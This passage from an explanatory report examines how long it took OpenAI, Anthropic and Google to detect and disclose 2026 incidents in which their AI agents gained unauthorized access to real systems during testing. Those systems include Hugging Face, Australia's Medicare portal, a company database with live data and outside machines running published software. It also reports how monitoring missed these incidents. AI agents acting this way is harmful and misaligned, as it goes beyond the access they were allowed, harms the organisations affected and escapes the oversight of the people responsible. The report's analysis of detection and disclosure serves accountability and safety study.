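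OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates this inquiry to July 17 and an alert from one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools to July 19. The alert led OpenAI to investigate an intrusion into its own research systems, but it did not yet connect the intrusion with Hugging Face. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack.

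In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The alert was internal, but it came three days after Hugging Face's public notice. Forlini reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Cases were abundant, so rarity does not explain the delay. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents had taken part. The delay was nine days counted from the attack's peak, or 12 days counted from July 8, when the main attack began. OpenAI lost that time in the later stages of detection latency, flagging the cases and recognizing what they meant.

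The agents also used login details for four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners and had seen no evidence of wider harm to them.

### Searches that started after Hugging Face

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorized access to a real organization, and four of those six involved the same organization.

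A two-day search found incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. A smaller search would probably have missed them, because a random 1% of the runs had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, software that Claude Mythos 5 had published to a public registry ran on 15 outside systems. The registry's security systems removed the software after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until its review. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

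Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so the earlier list of three was incomplete. The July search either missed the incident among the 141,006 runs it covered or covered too few runs to include it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Across that many runs, even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce thousands of false alarms. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12, at most 23 days after the company identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack. Most of the delay in finding it therefore came before the review, when nobody was looking for such incidents.

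Google's incidents took place in tests run by Irregular, the security company that had also worked with Anthropic. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings on July 27, so Anthropic's review may also have led to Google's discovery, although Google could have known earlier. Meta has also disclosed an incident linked to Irregular's tests.

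Hugging Face's detection therefore led to at least two of the other discoveries in the table, those at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, these incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### From discovery to notice

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare incident before it told the Australian government. Most legal reporting deadlines start at discovery. Such a deadline could have shortened this delay, but not the earlier one of up to 54 days.

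OpenAI emailed its warning to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there did not see it until almost 36 hours later, and they confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covered the prime minister's announcement on September 24.

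Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The damage appears to have been minor. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Officials also checked three other government sites that OpenAI's agents had visited and concluded the agents had used them normally.

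Google told the three affected companies but made no public announcement. It confirmed the incidents on September 18, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google reasoned that its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google did not consider the incidents a sign of misalignment. If other developers apply the same standard, the public record will omit cases in which an agent broke into a system and then stopped.

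### How typical these delays are

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a larger collection from Manifold Security, an AI security company. Manifold listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

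The median combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to announce it, so it does not measure detection latency. It may also be too low, because Manifold's count ended on October 30, 2026. An incident from mid-September could be included only if the company disclosed it within about six weeks. The count leaves out incidents that were disclosed later or that nobody ever notices.

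Privacy protection cannot explain why the earliest incidents in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for about three months or more. Anthropic had kept the records of its test runs and could search them without reading customers' conversations. In customers' sessions, privacy protection could add to the delay or, under zero data retention, prevent a later search.
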